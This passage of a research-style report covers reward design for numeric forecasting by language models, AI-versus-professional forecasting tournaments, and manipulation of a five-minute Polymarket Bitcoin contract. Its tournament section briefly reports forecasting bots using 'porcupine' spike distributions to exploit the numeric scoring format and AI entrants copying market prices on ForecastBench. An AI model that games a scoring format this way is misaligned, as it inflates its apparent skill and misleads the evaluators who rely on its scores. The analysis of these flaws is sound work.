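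|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | +0.67 | 0.11 | −0.17 |
| 4 | −1 | +3.67 | 0.36 | +0.08 |
| 8 | −9 | −4.33 | 0.36 | +0.08 |

Squared error pushes the model strongly away from 8. The set reward reinforces 8 as much as 4, even though the error of 8 is three times as large, because 8 is the only rollout above the recorded value. It discourages 3, which is on the same side of the recorded value as 4 but further from it.

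### What the set reward improved

Park and colleagues compared the two rewards on five sets of measurements, using Qwen3-4B with 12 rollouts per input and no written reasoning. In two tasks, the model reads code and predicts its running time on a graphics chip (latency) or its peak memory use. In the other three, it predicts a property of a molecule from its text formula: its solubility in water (ESOL), the energy change when it enters water (FreeSolv), or how readily it dissolves in fat rather than water (Lipophilicity). The point forecast is the average of 32 answers. The table also includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the recorded answers.

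| Task | Measure | Fine-tuning | Squared error | Set reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | Rank correlation | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Memory | Rank correlation | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| ESOL | Root-mean-square error | 0.881 | 0.878 | 0.871 |
| FreeSolv | Root-mean-square error | 2.755 | 2.561 | 2.360 |
| Lipophilicity | Root-mean-square error | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.776 |

The set reward did best on all five tasks, though its lead on ESOL was not statistically significant. Surprisingly, it beat the squared-error reward even on the molecule tasks, which are scored by squared error. Park and colleagues attribute this to errors cancelling when the averaged answers fall on both sides of the true value. On the latency task, the set reward raised the share of inputs for which this happened from 37.7% to 53.6%. The squared-error reward may also slow training, because GRPO learns by comparing rollouts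 and has little to compare once they are nearly identical.

Some of the gain could come from any reward that keeps the rollouts spread out. When Park and colleagues added a variance bonus to the squared-error reward, the FreeSolv error fell to 2.388, a drop equal to 86% of the set reward's improvement. The same bonus gave only a third of the improvement on Lipophilicity and none on latency, so the CRPS does seem to help on those tasks beyond spreading out the rollouts.

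### Why the distributions are still too narrow

Before any correction, the set reward's answers varied too little to be calibrated. Their typical standard deviation for a FreeSolv molecule was 0.31, while the forecast's typical error was 2.36. For Lipophilicity, the figures were 0.13 and 0.78. In a calibrated model, the standard deviation and the error would be similar. Park and colleagues measured the coverage of 90% intervals after using a separate correction to rescale each method's spread. Coverage was then off by an average of 3 percentage points with the set reward, compared with 15 for fine-tuning and 42 for squared error.

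The 53.6% figure supports the same conclusion. If the 12 rollouts and the recorded value all came from the same distribution, the recorded value would fall between the lowest and highest rollouts 11/13 of the time, or 85%. The model seems to have learned which inputs are hard to predict, but not how wide its distributions should be.

One cause is the small-sample bias described earlier, which gives the spread term in $R$ only $(K-1)/K$ of its proper weight. If $G(t)$ is the honest probability of an outcome up to $t$, the distribution of answers that scores best on average has

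$$F(t)=\tfrac12+\frac{K}{K-1}\Big(G(t)-\tfrac12\Big),$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. This is the honest distribution with a fraction $1/(2K)$ cut off each end. With 12 rollouts, the model does best by never giving an answer from the lowest or highest 4.2% of its belief. Its 90% intervals would then contain the outcome 82.5% of the time, and a bell curve for the factory with a standard deviation of 30 thousand would shrink to about 24 thousand. With four rollouts, coverage would fall to 67.5%.

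Park and colleagues acknowledge this bias in an appendix. They call the objective "slightly conservative" about spread and note that rewards from a limited number of rollouts need not be proper. They don't correct the bias, arguing that it vanishes as $K$ grows. When they varied $K$, the latency correlation rose from 0.59 with four rollouts to 0.65 with eight and 0.66 with 12 or 24, but a rank correlation doesn't measure whether a distribution is too narrow.

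Weather forecasters, who run sets of simulations called ensembles, leave out the self-comparisons, the remedy mentioned earlier. Their fair CRPS divides the sum over pairs by $2K(K-1)$ instead of $2K^2$. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) notes that this works only if the ensemble members are independent draws from one distribution. Separate rollouts meet this condition. In the example above, the fair version would credit the 8 with 0.67 and the 3 and 4 with −0.33 each.

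*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) explains that the plain CRPS is the right measure of quality when the sample is itself the forecast, so that a user gives each of 12 answers a probability of one twelfth. The fair version is better when the answers are draws from an underlying distribution that the trainer wants to improve.

The fair version also has a flaw. When all rollouts but one equal the recorded value, the last one can take any value without affecting the score. With a recorded value of 5, the sets 5, 5, 8 and 5, 5, 500 both get a perfect score of zero. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), which describes a weather model, therefore introduced an "almost fair" score that mixes in a little of the plain score. With a 5% weight on the plain score, the set 5, 5, 500 would score 2.75 instead of zero.

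This correction alone wouldn't fix Park and colleagues' model, because the factor of 11/12 is far too close to 1 to explain answers several times too close together. They also kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which they value because it puts tasks with different units on the same scale. Suppose many rollouts are spread evenly over a range. Their credits vary four times as much when the recorded value is at the end of the range as when it is in the middle. The division therefore quadruples the weight of outcomes in the middle relative to outcomes at the end, which narrows the distribution further.

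Repetition probably matters too. At 256 inputs per step, 300 steps cover the 6,000 training programs nearly 13 times. Each program has one recorded figure, so a model that has memorized the figure scores best by predicting it with no spread. The model may then be too confident about new programs.

The narrowing made the predicted distributions worse on the latency task. The set reward gave the best point forecasts there, but its CRPS was 0.339, worse than fine-tuning's 0.307. Excluding the hardest 2% of programs reverses the order, but those are the programs for which a wide distribution is most useful.

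### Rewards for ordered bins

*GPU Forecasters* tests stated distributions, using the three rewards introduced in the first section. The table shows how training with each reward changed GPT-OSS-20B's forecasts over the eight bins of speedup, which is how much faster a piece of code runs than a reference version. "Speedup found" is the share of the best available speedup that a programmer would get by testing only the model's highest-ranked candidates, averaged over several testing budgets.

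| Reward | Speedup found (percentage points) | Calibration error | Error of the likeliest bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bin only | −1.3 | −0.031 | +0.118 |
| Exact bin and CRPS | −1.1 | −0.025 | +0.100 |
| Exact bin and Brier | +2.1 | −0.106 | +0.130 |

The Brier version clearly improved calibration, since the untrained model's calibration error varied by only about 0.011 between repeated tests. The ranking results are much less certain, because the untrained model's speedup varied by about 3.9 points between repeats, more than any change in the table.

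The CRPS's weak result here may come from how the paper scaled it, since its credit for near misses might otherwise be expected to give it an advantage over the Brier score. Suppose the model believes that the answer is in one of two neighbouring bins, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Reporting those probabilities instead of certainty in the likelier bin raises the expected Brier reward by 0.16. It raises the expected CRPS reward by only 0.023, because the paper divides the CRPS by seven, the number of boundaries between bins. Both versions give the same point for the exact bin, so the CRPS version rewards honest probabilities only a seventh as strongly in this case. A fair test would have to vary the weight on each score.

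The error of the most likely bin, measured as the distance between its representative speedup and the actual speedup, rose under all three rewards. The bin nearest the median would be the best choice for reducing this error, but the exact-bin reward elicits the mode. Training on the exact bin alone also made the model confident about candidates that it got badly wrong, even though its calibration error fell slightly.

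### Quantiles in one pass

A model can also give a distribution without writing it out as text. In *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*, Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2025) replaced Mistral-7B's output layer, which chooses words, with one that outputs 200 quantiles of a product's price, and trained the model on product descriptions with pinball loss. This needs no reinforcement learning, because the trainer can calculate directly how each quantile should change.

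They compared it with the same model trained to output one number under squared error. On Amazon products, the median of the 200-quantile version was off by an average of 16.9% of the price, compared with 20.8% for the single number. Pinball loss reacts less to extreme prices than squared error does, which may explain the gap. The tendency of percentage errors to favour low forecasts probably doesn't explain it, because both versions trained on the logarithm of the price, and the mean of a roughly symmetric set of logarithms converts back to something close to the median price. Prices were also less extreme than in the raw data, because another language model had removed about 100,000 listings that it judged to be mispriced.

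Quantile outputs don't always help. Their rank correlation on the memory task in Park and colleagues' experiments was 0.62, compared with 0.92 for reinforcement learning with squared error. They also don't allow written reasoning, which a forecaster of world events would probably need to weigh conflicting news.

However, reasoning creates a problem for stated distributions. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) suggests that each answer draws on only part of the model's distribution, which would make its stated intervals too narrow. Averaging several stated distributions would help. Suppose half of the rollouts put all their probability on 100 thousand units and half on 200 thousand. In the factory example, their individual CRPS values average 50 thousand, but the pooled distribution scores 25 thousand, close to the honest forecast's 24 thousand.

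Sampling many answers takes a lot of compute, so *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) trains a small predictor to estimate the quantiles of a model's answers from its internal activity. The predictor also uses pinball loss, but it learns from the model's own samples instead of real outcomes, so an accurate predictor would reproduce any overconfidence in those samples.

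### Numbers from the real world

Results on measurements may not carry over to world events. A program takes nearly the same time from one run to the next, so a good forecast distribution for its running time mostly reflects what the model doesn't know. Next quarter's shipments also depend on things that nobody knows yet, and the trainer sees only one outcome.

The closest thing to a test on world events is Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, who trained models to research a stock and predict its return over the next one to 126 trading days. A forecast $p$ of a return $y$ earns nothing if it has the wrong sign. Otherwise it earns

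$$\frac{2\min(|p|,|y|)}{|p|+|y|}.$$

This reward elicits neither the mean nor the median. Suppose a stock has a 0.6 chance of rising 5% and a 0.4 chance of falling 5%. Forecasting the mean, a 1% rise, earns an average reward of 0.20, while forecasting a 5% rise earns an average of 0.60. Under squared error, the 5% forecast would score worse than a forecast of no change.

When returns are mostly luck, a forecast of the mean should be much smaller than the actual move. Guo and colleagues nonetheless treat it as a weakness that untrained models predict moves much smaller than those that occur. For their 30-billion-parameter model, the typical ratio of predicted to actual size rose from 0.18 before training to 0.86 afterwards. This change shows that the model learned to give the kind of answer that was rewarded, but an investor who treated its answers as expected returns would take far too much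 risk.

Supervised fine-tuning raised the model's score from 27.4 to 46.3 out of 100, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 54.7. Guo and colleagues selected the test questions partly by checking whether the evidence at the time agreed with what later happened. On all 412 candidate questions from the latest period, the model scored 35.2, while a simple trend-following rule scored 28.3. If returns followed a bell curve with a known spread, someone who tossed a coin for the direction and always predicted a move of 0.8 standard deviations would score about 33.

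Other work uses ordinary point errors. *Rethinking Post-Training Recipes for Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning to train Gemma-3-4B to revise a specialised model's forecasts of quantities such as exchange rates and commodity prices, using news and other text. In the fine-tuning stage, teaching the model to imitate the recorded numbers raised the relative squared error from 0.729, for the unrevised forecasts, to 1.266. Teaching it to imitate reasoning written without knowledge of the outcome, and using the recorded numbers only to select examples that had improved the forecast, lowered the error to 0.665.

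Language models may also have seen the answers in numerical archives during training. In *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the errors of two language models on search-trend data were 12 to 15% higher after their knowledge cutoff than before it. The errors of two specialised models that had not seen the data differed by less than 2% between the two periods.

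*Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a rare case in which researchers trained copies of one pretrained weather model on distributions and on thresholds. The model generates tokens much as a language model does. They trained one copy with the fair CRPS, which brought its 15-day forecasts within 1% of GenCast, a strong probabilistic model. They used GRPO to train another copy to predict lasting spells of extreme heat and cold, defined by thresholds, which raised its score by 0.0055 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two copies had different goals and training methods, so the results don't show which target works better.

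As of December 2026, nobody has published an experiment that trains the same language model on the same world events with threshold questions, point forecasts and distributions as alternative targets. Recent event forecasters such as Ye and colleagues' AlphaBet still train on yes/no outcomes or lists of possible answers. Turtel and colleagues' comparison of five scoring rules is a good template because it changed only the reward. However, the average answer was about seven times as long under one reward as under another, so the runs didn't use equal amounts of computing. An experiment on targets would have to control for that. It could take one set of recorded numbers, such as quarterly shipments from many factories, and train a separate copy of the model on each target. Testing all three copies at thresholds unseen in training would show whether training on the full number also improves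 yes/no forecasts.

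## Evidence from live tournaments and prediction markets

Until someone runs that experiment, the closest evidence comes from tournaments and prediction markets, where people and bots forecast both yes/no events and numbers with money or reputation at stake. Nobody assigns targets to questions at random, so this evidence can't isolate the effect of the target. It does show how AI systems compare with experts on each kind of question, and what traders do when money depends on a threshold.

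### Bots and professionals at Metaculus

In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, bots entered by companies and hobbyists give one probability for a yes/no question, a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question, and a full distribution for a numeric question, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answer a sample of the same questions in private, so the bots can't copy them. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals didn't answer, combines their forecasts, and compares this team with the professionals.

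If a yes/no question resolves yes, the bots' score is

$$100\,\ln\frac{\text{bots' probability}}{\text{professionals' probability}},$$

so a positive score means that the bots did better. The table gives the average scores that Metaculus reported for the second quarter of 2025 and those that Metaculus reported for spring 2026.

| Question type | Second quarter of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
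| Yes/no | −14.8 (55 questions) | −2.51 (63) |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 (17) | −5.02 (9) |
| Numeric | −23.2 (21) | +3.47 (21) |
| All | −20.03 (93) | −1.25 (99) |

On yes/no questions in 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 14% lower than the professionals did. By spring 2026, it was only 2.5% lower. The 2026 figure for numeric questions leaves out six of the 27. Given the overall score, those six must have averaged about +1, so including them would not reverse the bots' lead.

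Metaculus warns against putting much weight on these comparisons because the samples are small, and a rough calculation supports the warning. The overall score for spring 2026 has a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which implies that scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of about 18. If numeric questions vary that much, the average of 21 of them has a standard error of about 4, so the bots' +3.47 is within one standard error of zero. Their numeric score is 6 points above their yes/no score, a gap of only about 1.3 standard errors. The true uncertainty may be larger. Metaculus gives no confidence interval for the numeric questions because their scores failed a test of normality.

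The bots' improvement since 2025 is easier to establish. By the same method, they gained 27 points on numeric questions, or 2.7 standard errors, and 12 points on yes/no questions, or 2.0 standard errors. But the difference between the two gains is only 1.2 standard errors, so we can't conclude that the bots improved faster on numeric questions.

The overall gap has stayed small since then. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 tournament. A gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good.

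Which team seems to be ahead also depends on whether one counts wins or averages scores. In spring 2026 the professionals scored better than the bots on 64% of the questions. If each question were a fair coin toss, the professionals would win at least that many less than 1% of the time. The average scores were still nearly equal, because the bots won many of their questions by larger margins.

### Spikes, rejected forecasts and topics

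Some of the numeric scores may reflect the format rather than forecasting skill. Metaculus found bot makers using the spike trick described earlier on questions whose answer had to be a whole number. They put no probability on the values between whole numbers, which produces what Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". Bots can submit one through the site's programming interface, while people have to draw their distributions on a screen. When Metaculus finds this problem, it converts the question to a discrete format, which scores the probability of each possible count.

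Even one missed case could matter in a sample this small. Suppose a platform stores distributions as narrow bins and only one bin in four contains a whole number. Moving all the probability into those bins quadruples the density there. If the formula above applies to densities, that adds $100\ln 4$, or 139 points, on a single question. Averaged over 21 questions, the gain is 6.6 points, almost twice the bots' lead. If only one of the ten bots did this, the team's average density would rise by 30%, and the average gain over the 21 questions would be 1.2 points.

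There is no evidence that a case like this affected the spring comparison. The maker of the winning bot, GreeneiBot2, says the bot builds spikes into its numeric forecasts, but spikes can reflect what a forecaster believes. For example, if a central bank moves its interest rate in quarter-point steps, some values are likely and the values between them are nearly impossible.

Metaculus's software also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's stated range. This check applies to people too, but it means bots avoid the penalty for their worst numeric answers. Metaculus combines a team's forecasts by taking the median probability for yes/no questions and averaging the distributions for numeric ones. Averaging distributions that disagree produces a wider distribution, which helps a team whose members are each too confident.

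The biggest obstacle is that the question types cover different topics. One numeric question in spring 2026 asked for the average US gasoline price in April, a figure with a long published history. One yes/no question asked whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on May 1, which has no comparable history. Because both teams answer the same questions, a question that is hard for everyone doesn't count against the bots. But if bots are especially good at finding and extrapolating data, they will do relatively well on numeric questions even if the target makes no difference.

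A tournament could separate the two by asking about the same quantity in both forms. Half the bots would give a distribution for Tesla's deliveries, and the other half would give the probability that deliveries exceed a threshold. The organiser could then calculate the probability of exceeding that threshold from the first group's distributions and compare the two groups' Brier scores.

### ForecastBench and borrowed prices

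ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows that topic alone can produce a gap of this kind. It has compared AI systems with superforecasters, people chosen for their outstanding records, using only yes/no questions. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from data series such as stock prices and temperatures, and the other half from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The institute planned to add quantile questions in autumn 2026.

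The AI systems caught up with the superforecasters sooner on the data-series questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* dates the first match on those questions to May 2026. By July, a system from Cassi AI had become the first to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, though the difference was well within the margin of error. Both halves used a yes/no outcome as the target, so the choice of target can't explain the difference in timing. Metaculus's numeric questions also draw heavily on published data, so the bots' better score on them might have the same cause.

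Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) argues that yes/no questions are a poor guide to what decision-makers need. It reports that most questions from Good Judgment's clients have several possible answers or ask about a number, and require a probability distribution. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in how they compare with AI forecasts, but its complaint about the format is fair.

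Another problem, according to the same article, is that some entrants copy market prices. For questions from prediction platforms, ForecastBench can include the platform's current forecast in the prompt. GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with those forecasts, and 26 of its 122 answers matched them exactly.

If a model knows nothing that traders don't, the market price is its best estimate, and a strictly proper scoring rule rewards it for reporting that estimate. Repeating the price therefore doesn't cheat the rule, but a good score earned this way is weak evidence that the model could forecast an event that has no market.

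*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), written by an analyst under a pseudonym, examined 527 ForecastBench entries with at least 50 resolved questions from prediction platforms to measure how much entrants add to the market price. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. The comparison is somewhat harsh because ForecastBench scores entries against the price on the day forecasts are due, while the prompt gives them a price from ten days earlier.

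Dominus therefore also calculated the score for submitting the older price unchanged. It was 70.9 on the benchmark's scale, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Three quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no higher.

ForecastBench also runs its own models on the same questions with and without the market price. Without it, they typically scored 51.5, hardly better than always answering 50%. With it, they scored 68.1, which is less than they would have scored by repeating the price. This is strong evidence that most of these simple models' measured skill comes from the price. It doesn't show that the best entries also rely on the price, since good forecasts resemble good prices however the forecaster arrives at them. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

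Copying a market's forecast is easier when the target is a yes/no outcome, because prediction markets publish probabilities for thousands of such questions, but few publish a full distribution for a numerical quantity. An organiser who keeps the yes/no format can discourage copying by rewarding only improvement over the market price, as mentioned earlier.

Comparisons between different sets of questions can also change over time. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and ForecastBench compares them with newer AI forecasts by adjusting for question difficulty. Their published score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The scale depends on the average difficulty of all the questions, and the newer questions were harder. If the set of questions affects scores this much when all of them are yes/no, comparing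 a raw score on yes/no questions with one on numerical questions would be even less meaningful.

### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

In prediction markets, unlike in most of these tournaments, a forecaster can profit by moving the outcome. The clearest case is a Polymarket contract on the price of Bitcoin, which launched on February 12, 2026 and is the main subject of *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*. The contract pays \$1 if Bitcoin is worth at least as much at the end of a five-minute window as at the start, and nothing otherwise. A new window opens every five minutes, day and night. Until August 2026, the result depended on one reading of a price feed at the start and another at the end.

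Someone who holds the "up" contract can try to win by buying Bitcoin just before the window closes. The feed combines prices from many exchanges, but a large order on one exchange can still move it, because traders who exploit price gaps between exchanges keep their prices close together. The paper studies Binance, the largest exchange, whose price usually stays within about 0.025% of the feed.

As soon as the contract launched, net order flow on Binance (the imbalance between buying and selling) rose in the final ten seconds of each window. It was about 50% higher than before any of Polymarket's short-term Bitcoin contracts existed. The rise was about 3.9 times as large in the 6% of windows where "up" and "down" were almost equally likely just before the close, when a small push is most likely to decide the result. Within ten seconds after the close, the price reversed about a quarter of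 its final move in those windows and a tenth in the others. If the late orders had reflected real news, the price should not have reversed.

The paper then labels a window as manipulated if its final burst of trading, relative to the window's usual order flow, was in the top tenth. About 1,600 windows met this criterion, and they were more common at night and on weekends, when trading is thin and the same order moves the price further. The table shows how often the less likely side won when the final burst favoured it, compared with normal windows.

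| Contract prices before the burst | Manipulated windows | Normal windows |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly even | 65% | 41% |
| One side at 90 to 100% | 34% | 1% |

Traders who held a nearly certain bet therefore lost it about a third of the time when a burst went against them. Those percentages alone don't prove manipulation, because a large burst of selling makes "down" more likely to win regardless of the seller's motive. The quick reversals and the concentration in close windows are better evidence of manipulation.

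The main innocent explanation is hedging, since a dealer who has sold many contracts might trade Bitcoin to offset the risk. The paper argues that a dealer would build up such a position gradually over the window, and that little is left to hedge when one side is almost certain to win. The first argument is weaker for windows with a close outcome, because the hedge for a yes/no contract can change abruptly in the last seconds. The second is convincing, because hedging can't easily explain why so many nearly certain bets failed.

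Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so the paper can also track profits and losses by account. It identifies 821 of the roughly 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. They made \$8.2 million in the manipulated windows, an average of about \$5,000 per window, and broke even in the rest. Ordinary traders lost \$7.6 million in the manipulated windows, and professional market makers lost \$0.6 million. Because the paper picked the suspected accounts by their profits, some were probably just lucky, and the \$8.2 million may overstate the profits from manipulation. These figures all come from one contract over about two months.

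In the paper's model, the contract can also make Bitcoin's own price less informative. After someone buys "up" contracts, Bitcoin dealers know that a late purchase of Bitcoin might be an attempt to push up the price rather than a sign of good news, so they raise the price less in response. Genuine late news then has less effect on the closing price, which lowers the odds of winning for everyone who holds "up", including people who never manipulate anything.

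On August 7, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and a week later it set the averaging period at 60 seconds. With that average, a push in the last ten seconds moves the settlement price only a sixth as much. The unusual trading before the close largely disappeared, and the remaining bursts no longer helped the side they favoured. The paper's method identifies 921 accounts that made \$7.4 million in manipulated windows in the 79 days before the change, and the same accounts made \$8,000 in the 79 days after it. Accounts chosen for their past profits would usually do worse later anyway, so the change in trading before the close is stronger evidence that the new rule worked.

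### Thresholds, short windows and single prices

The yes/no payoff shaped the manipulation. When a contract jumps from \$0 to \$1 at a threshold, a trader can save their effort for the windows when a tiny price change decides the payout. The extra trading was concentrated in those windows, consistent with the earlier calculation of what moving the price is worth.

But the threshold alone wasn't enough to cause manipulation. Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract had the same payoff and settled on the same kind of single reading, yet order flow before its close rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price. The five-minute contract also kept its threshold after August, when the manipulation nearly vanished.

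A longer window gives the price more time to move away from the threshold. If Bitcoin's price follows a random walk, its typical move grows with the square root of time, so it finishes within a given small distance of its starting point about $\sqrt3$, or 1.7, times as often after five minutes as after fifteen. If the extra trading were proportional to the number of close finishes, tripling the window would reduce a 50% rise to about 29%. The observed 7% is much lower, so something else must also differ between the contracts, perhaps the amount of money at stake near the close.

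The study compared window lengths and ways of recording Bitcoin's price, but it included no index contracts, which would have paid in proportion to that price. It therefore can't show how much manipulation an index contract would have prevented. It does support a warning about thresholds on prices that traders can move, especially when a single reading after a few minutes decides the result. Elections and official inflation figures don't have this weakness, because nobody can change them by placing a large order in the last ten seconds.

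Trainers who turn market prices into yes/no questions can use the same remedy. They can ask whether a share's average price over the final hour exceeds \$150, rather than whether its closing price does. The answer is still yes or no, but it depends less on a brief jump that research could not have predicted.

### Reading a distribution off a ladder of contracts

The prices of yes/no contracts on several thresholds for the same number imply a rough probability distribution for that number. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank's market for economic statistics used contracts of this kind. Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, now offers contracts on economic figures.

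A market could offer five contracts on the factory's shipments, each paying \$1 if shipments exceed its threshold. If we ignore fees and traders' attitudes to risk, each contract's price is the probability that shipments exceed its threshold, and the difference between the prices at two neighbouring thresholds is the probability that shipments fall between them.

| Contract | Price | Range above this threshold | Probability of that range |
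|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80 thousand | \$0.98 | 80 to 110 thousand | 0.14 |
| Above 110 thousand | \$0.84 | 110 to 140 thousand | 0.34 |
| Above 140 thousand | \$0.50 | 140 to 170 thousand | 0.34 |
| Above 170 thousand | \$0.16 | 170 to 200 thousand | 0.14 |
| Above 200 thousand | \$0.02 | Over 200 thousand | 0.02 |

The remaining 0.02 belongs to shipments of 80 thousand or less. The median is 140 thousand, because that contract costs \$0.50.

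Trading helps keep such a ladder consistent. Suppose the contract for more than 170 thousand rose to \$0.55 while the one for more than 140 thousand stayed at \$0.50. A trader could sell the first, buy the second and keep the \$0.05 difference. If shipments exceeded 170 thousand, both contracts would pay \$1 and cancel out. If shipments landed between 140 and 170 thousand, the trader would collect another dollar, and otherwise neither contract would pay. Fees and a shortage of buyers can leave small inconsistencies in place, but traders can profit from large ones without risk.

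The ladder gives little information about the distribution beyond its ends. If we put each range's probability at a plausible midpoint, with 215 thousand for the top range, the standard deviation is about 31 thousand. If we put the top range's probability at 400 thousand instead, to represent a small chance of a huge order, the standard deviation is about 47 thousand, even though no price has changed. Small pricing errors also have the largest proportional effect at the ends. If each price could be off by a cent, the probability of 110 to 140 thousand is between 0.32 and 0.36, but the probability of more than 200 thousand is between 0.01 and 0.03.

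An evaluator can approximate the CRPS of the distribution implied by the ladder by adding up the contracts' Brier scores and multiplying by the gap between thresholds. If the factory ships 150 thousand units, the five Brier scores add up to 0.30, and multiplying by 30 thousand gives about 9 thousand. The exact CRPS for a bell curve that fits these prices, with a mean of 140 thousand and a standard deviation of 30 thousand, is 8.3 thousand. An organiser could use the same calculation to compare an AI system's distribution with the market's, even though traders only bought and sold yes/no contracts.

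A ladder of threshold contracts doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate an outcome. When the thresholds are closely spaced, the outcome always finishes near one of them, so anyone who can move it can profit by concentrating bets on that threshold and pushing the outcome across it. Someone who holds equally many contracts at every threshold doesn't get this advantage, because their payoff rises roughly in proportion to the outcome, as with an index contract.

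Evidence on the accuracy of ladders comes mainly from economic statistics. *Settlement Manipulation* cites Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), a study of Kalshi's macroeconomic contracts, as recent support for the view that market prices forecast as accurately as expert judgment. A market that is accurate overall can still misprice part of a ladder. It can get the middle of the distribution right but overprice the extremes, as the participants in the pari-mutuel experiments did.

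Checking whether prices for extreme outcomes are right takes a long time. If the top contract on a monthly statistic usually costs \$0.02 and that price is right, it should pay about once every four years. An analyst could pool several statistics to get an answer sooner, but one recession can push unemployment, inflation and retail sales to extremes in the same month, so these wouldn't be independent tests.

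The topics also limit what we can learn about AI forecasters from such a record. Economic statistics have regular release dates, decades of past values and many professional forecasters, which make it easier to price a distribution. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, and that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to less traditional ones. A ladder on next month's inflation can't show how well AI systems would forecast a number with no such history, such as how many units a factory will ship in the first quarter after a strike.
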